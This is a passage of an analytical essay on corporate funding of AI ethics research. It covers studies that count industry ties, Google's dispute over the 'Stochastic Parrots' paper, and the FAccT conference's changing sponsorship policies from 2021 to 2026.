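Another defence, made in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on the Open Questions blog, concedes that philosophers with industry ties have a conflict of interest, but calls it insignificant because the "vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative". If companies have been trying to buy philosophers' approval, they have had little success. But criticism can be useful to a company, as *Gender Shades* was to Microsoft and IBM, which improved their systems afterwards. And the Abdallas counted computer scientists, who may be less critical than philosophers.

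Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who was about to join Berkeley's faculty, made a better case for concern at NeurIPS in December 2020. According to VentureBeat, she said she would refuse Google's money. She argued that one person might manage to keep funding and research apart, but that if many people take money from the same source, the whole community will shift towards work that serves that source. Counting funded professors could not reveal such a shift.

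Abdalla and Abdalla want all researchers to publish their complete funding history, and universities to state whether companies should be able to fund individual researchers directly. For people who study technology's effects on society, they also call for sequestration, which would require financial independence. They propose separating AI ethics from computer science departments so that companies could keep funding technical work. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Mohamed Abdalla compared this to the separation of bioethics from medicine and said that nobody in the new department should have any relationship with the companies.

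A ban on past ties would exclude 32 of the 33 people in Abdalla's count, and Abdalla himself as a former Google intern, so the rule would have to apply to current and future funding. The new department would also need other funders and access to systems that companies guard as trade secrets. The brothers suggest tax reform to pay for public research and laws that would open the systems to unaffiliated academics. Both measures depend on governments, so universities could not carry out the whole plan alone.

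### Later measurements

Mohamed Abdalla went on to study natural language processing, the field behind chatbots and machine translation. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched 78,187 papers for authors from the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 5 per cent in 2017 to 14 per cent in 2022. The team also read the CVs of authors from the field's main 2022 conference. Of the faculty with information online, 66 per cent had received industry funding (72 per cent in the US and 38 per cent in Europe), so a career in the field is evidently possible without company grants. The study measured the companies' presence but did not test whether it changed anyone's conclusions.

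Research on social media offers the closest thing to a test of influence. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals for funding, collaboration or employment ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted only ties from the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover, which makes their figures much easier to interpret than a count over whole careers. They found ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent showed any tie in the published text. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that the rules covered.

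Only 21 per cent of individual authors had ties, which shows how counting by paper raises the figure. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration.

The study also weakens the case for relying on peer review. About a third of the academic editors had ties to the companies, as did 30 per cent of the reviewers who agreed to be named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editor and reviewers. This estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 named ones. It also uses a strict standard, under which a paper counts as having ties if one reviewer recently wrote something with a Microsoft employee.

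The researchers then sorted the papers into five topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This fits the charge of capture, since a company would probably rather have scientists study its users' mistakes than its product. But the researchers could not tell whether company ties changed what scientists studied or whether companies chose scientists who were already studying misinformation. A few prolific groups could also account for much of the difference, because the ties were so concentrated and the largest topic had only 82 papers.

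*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) compared AI papers at ten leading conferences by source of funding. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Better computers or better-known researchers might explain this as easily as the funding itself. Only about a tenth of the papers acknowledged industry money, far less than the CV studies might suggest, because acknowledgements cover a single project rather than a whole career. None of the ten conferences specialises in ethics, and citation counts do not show what a paper recommended.

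Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers on AI ethics, which would test the Abdallas' claim more directly. A researcher could take several years of FAccT papers, record whether each recommends a technical fix, a legal limit or a ban, and compare authors with and without company money. The main difficulty would be finding out who had the money. The brothers called missing funding information their biggest obstacle, and because of it they couldn't classify a third of their ethics faculty.

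## 2021 to 2026: FAccT's suspension of Google and the rules that followed

The Grey Hoodie Project counted academics who had taken company money, but it had little evidence of a company interfering with a particular paper. A clear case emerged at Google three months after the preprint. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, had by then moved from Microsoft to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. The paper warned that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, could do the most harm to marginalised people, and questioned whether high benchmark scores showed any understanding of language. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

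Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had not left enough time for internal review and had ignored recent work on reducing the models' energy use and bias. Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru said Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

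A draft obtained by VentureBeat listed Mitchell and three other Google researchers as authors. The published paper left out the other three and listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". VentureBeat also noted a Reuters report that a co-author of a different Google paper had complained of "deeply insidious" edits by the company's lawyers.

This is better evidence of influence and intent than a count of grants, because Google's managers intervened openly and the list of authors changed. But the managers had authority over Google's employees that a company doesn't have over a professor with one of its grants. Bender kept her name on the paper. Dean may have been right about the missing references, but peer review is meant to catch such gaps, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Google was sponsoring FAccT at the time, so its sponsorship had not given it a veto over the paper.

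### The suspension

On 2 March 2021, the day before that year's FAccT conference opened, its sponsorship co-chair, Michael Ekstrand, confirmed that FAccT had suspended Google as a sponsor. He told VentureBeat that the executive committee thought Google's sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community" and would impede the conference's strategic plan. One of the plan's goals is to remain "an independent conference not beholden to anyone".

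Ekstrand's statement did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, but Gebru had co-founded the conference and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs that year. The committee may have acted as much out of loyalty to two colleagues as out of worry about corporate influence. It kept Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, as sponsors.

In May 2021 Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, also said they would stop taking Google's money. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI with Rediet Abebe, who had already refused Google's money for her own research.

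The following year FAccT's steering committee of about 70 people voted on possible sponsors and rejected Google and Meta. The rules favoured acceptance. A returning sponsor faced a vote only if at least two members objected, and was rejected only if a majority voted against it. DeepMind was accepted again, so FAccT still received money from Google's parent company. According to Barocas and Hildebrandt's *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), the committee might find it hard to avoid rejecting only companies with a recent scandal, even when others were much like them.

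The review also published the 2022 accounts. Companies gave 71 per cent of the $365,000 in sponsorship. DeepMind, Amazon and Sony AI each paid $75,000, as did Luminate, a foundation set up by Pierre Omidyar, another backer of the MIT-Harvard ethics fund. Sponsorship covered nearly half of the conference's $786,500 in expenses, and company money covered a third. Registration fees brought in only $187,000. Most of the rest came from a one-off ACM grant that was about to run out.

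FAccT spent $270,000 that year on travel and accessibility grants, a diversity scholarship programme and a community keynote, slightly more than the $260,000 it received from companies. To replace the company money, it would have had to collect about 2.4 times as much in fees from attendees.

### The charge against the conference itself

Suspending Google did not satisfy critics who thought the industry as a whole had too much power at FAccT. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argued that the conference mainly helped companies certify their commitment to ethics. Technology firms sponsored it and employed at least nine members of its steering committee. In Barcelona in 2020, Facebook hosted a reception in a restaurant that Young and colleagues compared to a wine cave.

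They mainly argued that FAccT's proceedings presented company-funded studies and attacks on the industry as equally authoritative. They said that critics who reviewed or published there were therefore lending their credibility to work they would not otherwise have endorsed.

Google had also paid for some of the criticism. Its AI ethics team rented a flower shop near the 2020 conference for a fair where groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition ran tables and workshops. Young and colleagues call the fair the most successful example of activist perspectives at FAccT so far, but add that it made Google look radical. On this reasoning, Google benefits from funding its opponents as well as from funding parties, so it is hard to say what sponsorship could count as evidence against capture.

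Their central example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a start-up that screens job applicants. Applicants play twelve short games, and a model compares their results with those of an employer's best current staff. Pymetrics said its models met the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If half of male applicants pass, for example, at least 40 per cent of women should.

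In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected Pymetrics' source code and found that it applied the rule correctly. The software didn't use race or sex to train the models, and the auditors could not trick it into passing a biased one. They also found that it would not stop an employee from skipping the fairness test. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent that, which the auditors thought was reasonable.

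Young and colleagues objected that Pymetrics had paid the auditors' university, Northeastern, and had agreed the scope of the audit in advance. Four of the eight authors on the paper about the audit worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted it if the results had been unfavorable to Pymetrics.

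The paper discloses the payment and defends it at length. The auditors worried that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working for free. The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before Pymetrics saw the findings. The company did not know which tests to expect. It could read drafts and had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, but the auditors kept final say over the text and the right to publish unfavorable results. Pymetrics contributed to the paper's background and discussion but, according to a footnote, did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

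In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson also links to the contract, the budget, his non-compete agreement and a lightly redacted final report, which the audit team wrote without the company. These documents make the audit easier to check than most company-funded studies in this dispute.

These terms protected the auditors' findings well, but not their choice of questions. The auditors had agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Asian women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. This is a large gap, because a program that scored a big pool of applicants at random would probably satisfy the four-fifths rule too. An employer could accept every finding in the paper and still know little about whether to buy the product.

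Two of the critics' other points are weaker. They suggest that reviewers, who did not know the authors' names, may not have known that Pymetrics had paid. But the published paper twice says "Major University" instead of "Northeastern", probably a leftover from the anonymous version, and one of these is in the passage about payment. So reviewers could probably read about the payment, though not that the chief executive was an author. The critics also say that Pymetrics later used the paper to advertise its product as "independently audited". But they date the company page they cite to May 2020, before the audit took place, so unless the date is wrong, the page can't show how Pymetrics used the paper.

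One audit of a start-up is also weak evidence that Big Tech had captured a whole conference. Young and colleagues did not count how many FAccT papers had similar arrangements, or compare them with the rest. And FAccT published their attack on the conference. They reply, drawing on critics of the modern university, that academic criticism of an institution helps to legitimise it. That may sometimes be true, but by that reasoning neither rejecting the paper nor accepting it could have counted in FAccT's favour.

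Their practical proposals don't depend on the whole theory. They wanted the ACM to build a registry of research funding, so readers would not have to rely on each author's disclosure. They also wanted FAccT to hold explicit debates and to give activists many more places, perhaps a majority. They disclosed that Young had recently interned at Microsoft Research and that they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor socially.

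### The 2023 review

FAccT's executive committee had meanwhile asked Solon Barocas and Mireille Hildebrandt to review its sponsorship policy, including the option of taking money only from foundations. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, a conflict they acknowledge in the review. He had also advised Wilson's team on the design of the Pymetrics audit. Hildebrandt held posts at two European universities. Their instructions covered sponsorship of the conference but not company funding of the research presented there, so they could not address cases like Pymetrics.

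They identified six risks. Sponsors might distort the research agenda, compromise the integrity of results, or gain undeserved legitimacy. Their presence might keep some people away. They might also gain an advantage in recruiting, since the largest sponsors received contact details for attendees who agreed to share them. A conference that depended on their money might find it hard to refuse their demands.

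Barocas and Hildebrandt nevertheless favoured keeping corporate sponsors. The money lowered registration fees and paid for travel, which helped students, civil society groups and scholars from poorer countries most. By their figures, the essentials of the 2022 conference cost $386,500, nearly $200,000 more than fees brought in. The items they list as essential add up to $336,500, so they seem to have included the $50,000 for invited speakers, and the gap for essentials alone was about $150,000. Either way, the conference needed sponsors unless fees rose or the ACM covered the loss.

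They also described sponsorship as a kind of tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. They would prefer public funding, raised through real taxes and distributed by independent public bodies, but many countries offer little of it. Unlike a taxpayer, however, a sponsor that dislikes how its money is spent can stop paying at any time, which is why the review lists coercion as a risk.

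Their argument about foundations is stronger. Many foundations get their money from technology fortunes, have the donors on their boards and invest in companies FAccT might want to avoid. If the conference relied on foundations, it would also compete for grants with civil society groups that have no other source of funding.

The review found that 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference. Seven of them worked at Microsoft, although it had given only $5,000 in 2022, the least of any sponsor. The 18 could not outvote the rest of the committee, but a vote was valid with only 37 participants, of whom they could have been almost half. The review proposed that each organisation have at most two steering committee members, and that anyone employed or funded by a prospective sponsor or its direct competitors stay out of the vote.

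The review also proposed that no sponsor should provide more than 20 per cent of total sponsorship. This would have changed little, because the four largest sponsors each gave 20.5 per cent in 2022 and would each have had to give only $2,000 less. Five companies could still have supplied all the money by giving 20 per cent each. The review's proposed quotas by sector would have done more, since the eventual goal was for industry to provide less than other sources, though the review expressed doubt that this was possible.

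Barocas and Hildebrandt rejected detailed criteria for judging companies because they thought these would lead to legalistic quarrels and let any company that passed present its acceptance as proof of good conduct. They preferred a statement that accepting money does not mean endorsing the sponsor. They argued that FAccT would then need to reject only sponsors that worked against its goals. Their example of an egregious case was Palantir, a data company that had worked for US immigration enforcement. This reasoning made it easier for Google and Meta to return.

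In August 2023 the steering committee had not yet approved the recommendations. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, an undated page on its website, adopts some of them and does not address others.

| Subject | Proposal in the 2023 review | Posted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | State that accepting money does not imply it | Adopted |
| Accounts | Publish online, with each sponsor's amount | Budget shown at the town hall, final figures on the conference's Slack |
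| Largest sponsor | At most 20% of sponsorship | No limit stated |
| Mix of sponsors | Quotas by sector | None stated |
| Votes on sponsors | Exclude members with ties to the company or its competitors | No exclusion stated |

The posted policy keeps the earlier safeguards. Sponsors have no say over papers or speakers, and their money goes into a common fund, so they cannot pay for a favoured session. Under the policy, FAccT also does not support sponsors' recruitment or brand-promotion events, which seems to rule out receptions like Facebook's. These rules limit what sponsors can do directly, but they do not stop researchers from being cautious about offending them. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, adapted its policy on sponsors' conflicts of interest from FAccT's.

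### The sponsors return

By 2025 Meta was a sponsor again. In *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025), ACM thanked Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok and two non-corporate supporters. One was Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Google had merged DeepMind with its main AI research group in 2023, so FAccT could no longer take DeepMind's money while excluding Google. ACM did not give the amounts.

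At the town hall in Athens that year, a speaker who raised concerns about corporate funding received a standing ovation. Opinion was more divided in the online poll that Dudy and colleagues ran over the following weeks. Thirty-four per cent of respondents agreed that FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big corporations, 43 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. Thirty-eight per cent agreed that it should take only the minimum industry money needed to operate, while 28 per cent disagreed.

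In the poll's clearest result on money, 72 per cent opposed cutting reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, and 3 per cent were in favour. This doesn't necessarily show support for sponsorship, because the statement joined two questions. Someone who wanted every company gone could still have voted against it to protect the travel grants. A statement that FAccT should scrutinise the prominence of corporate papers also won 72 per cent support, but it began with a call to include more people and topics from outside the US and Europe, which was popular anyway.

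The 128 voters chose to take part and equalled about 6.5 per cent of the membership of the conference's main Slack channel. They were anonymous, so nobody can tell how many worked for sponsors. One person could also have voted more than once from different devices. The poll is good evidence that not everyone agreed with the ovation, but the gap between 34 and 43 per cent is too small to show what most of the community wants. Google provided the researchers' computing resources.

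Company employees still helped run the conference in 2026. One of FAccT's four programme chairs worked at Google, and one of the chairs of CRAFT, the track meant to bring in critical and non-academic work, worked at Meta. Both sponsorship chairs were at universities, though one had previously worked at Sony AI. The area chairs, who help oversee paper reviews, included Wilson, the Pymetrics auditor, and Krafft, who had co-written the attack on that audit. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, was also an area chair, as were two of the Google researchers whose names had disappeared from the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.
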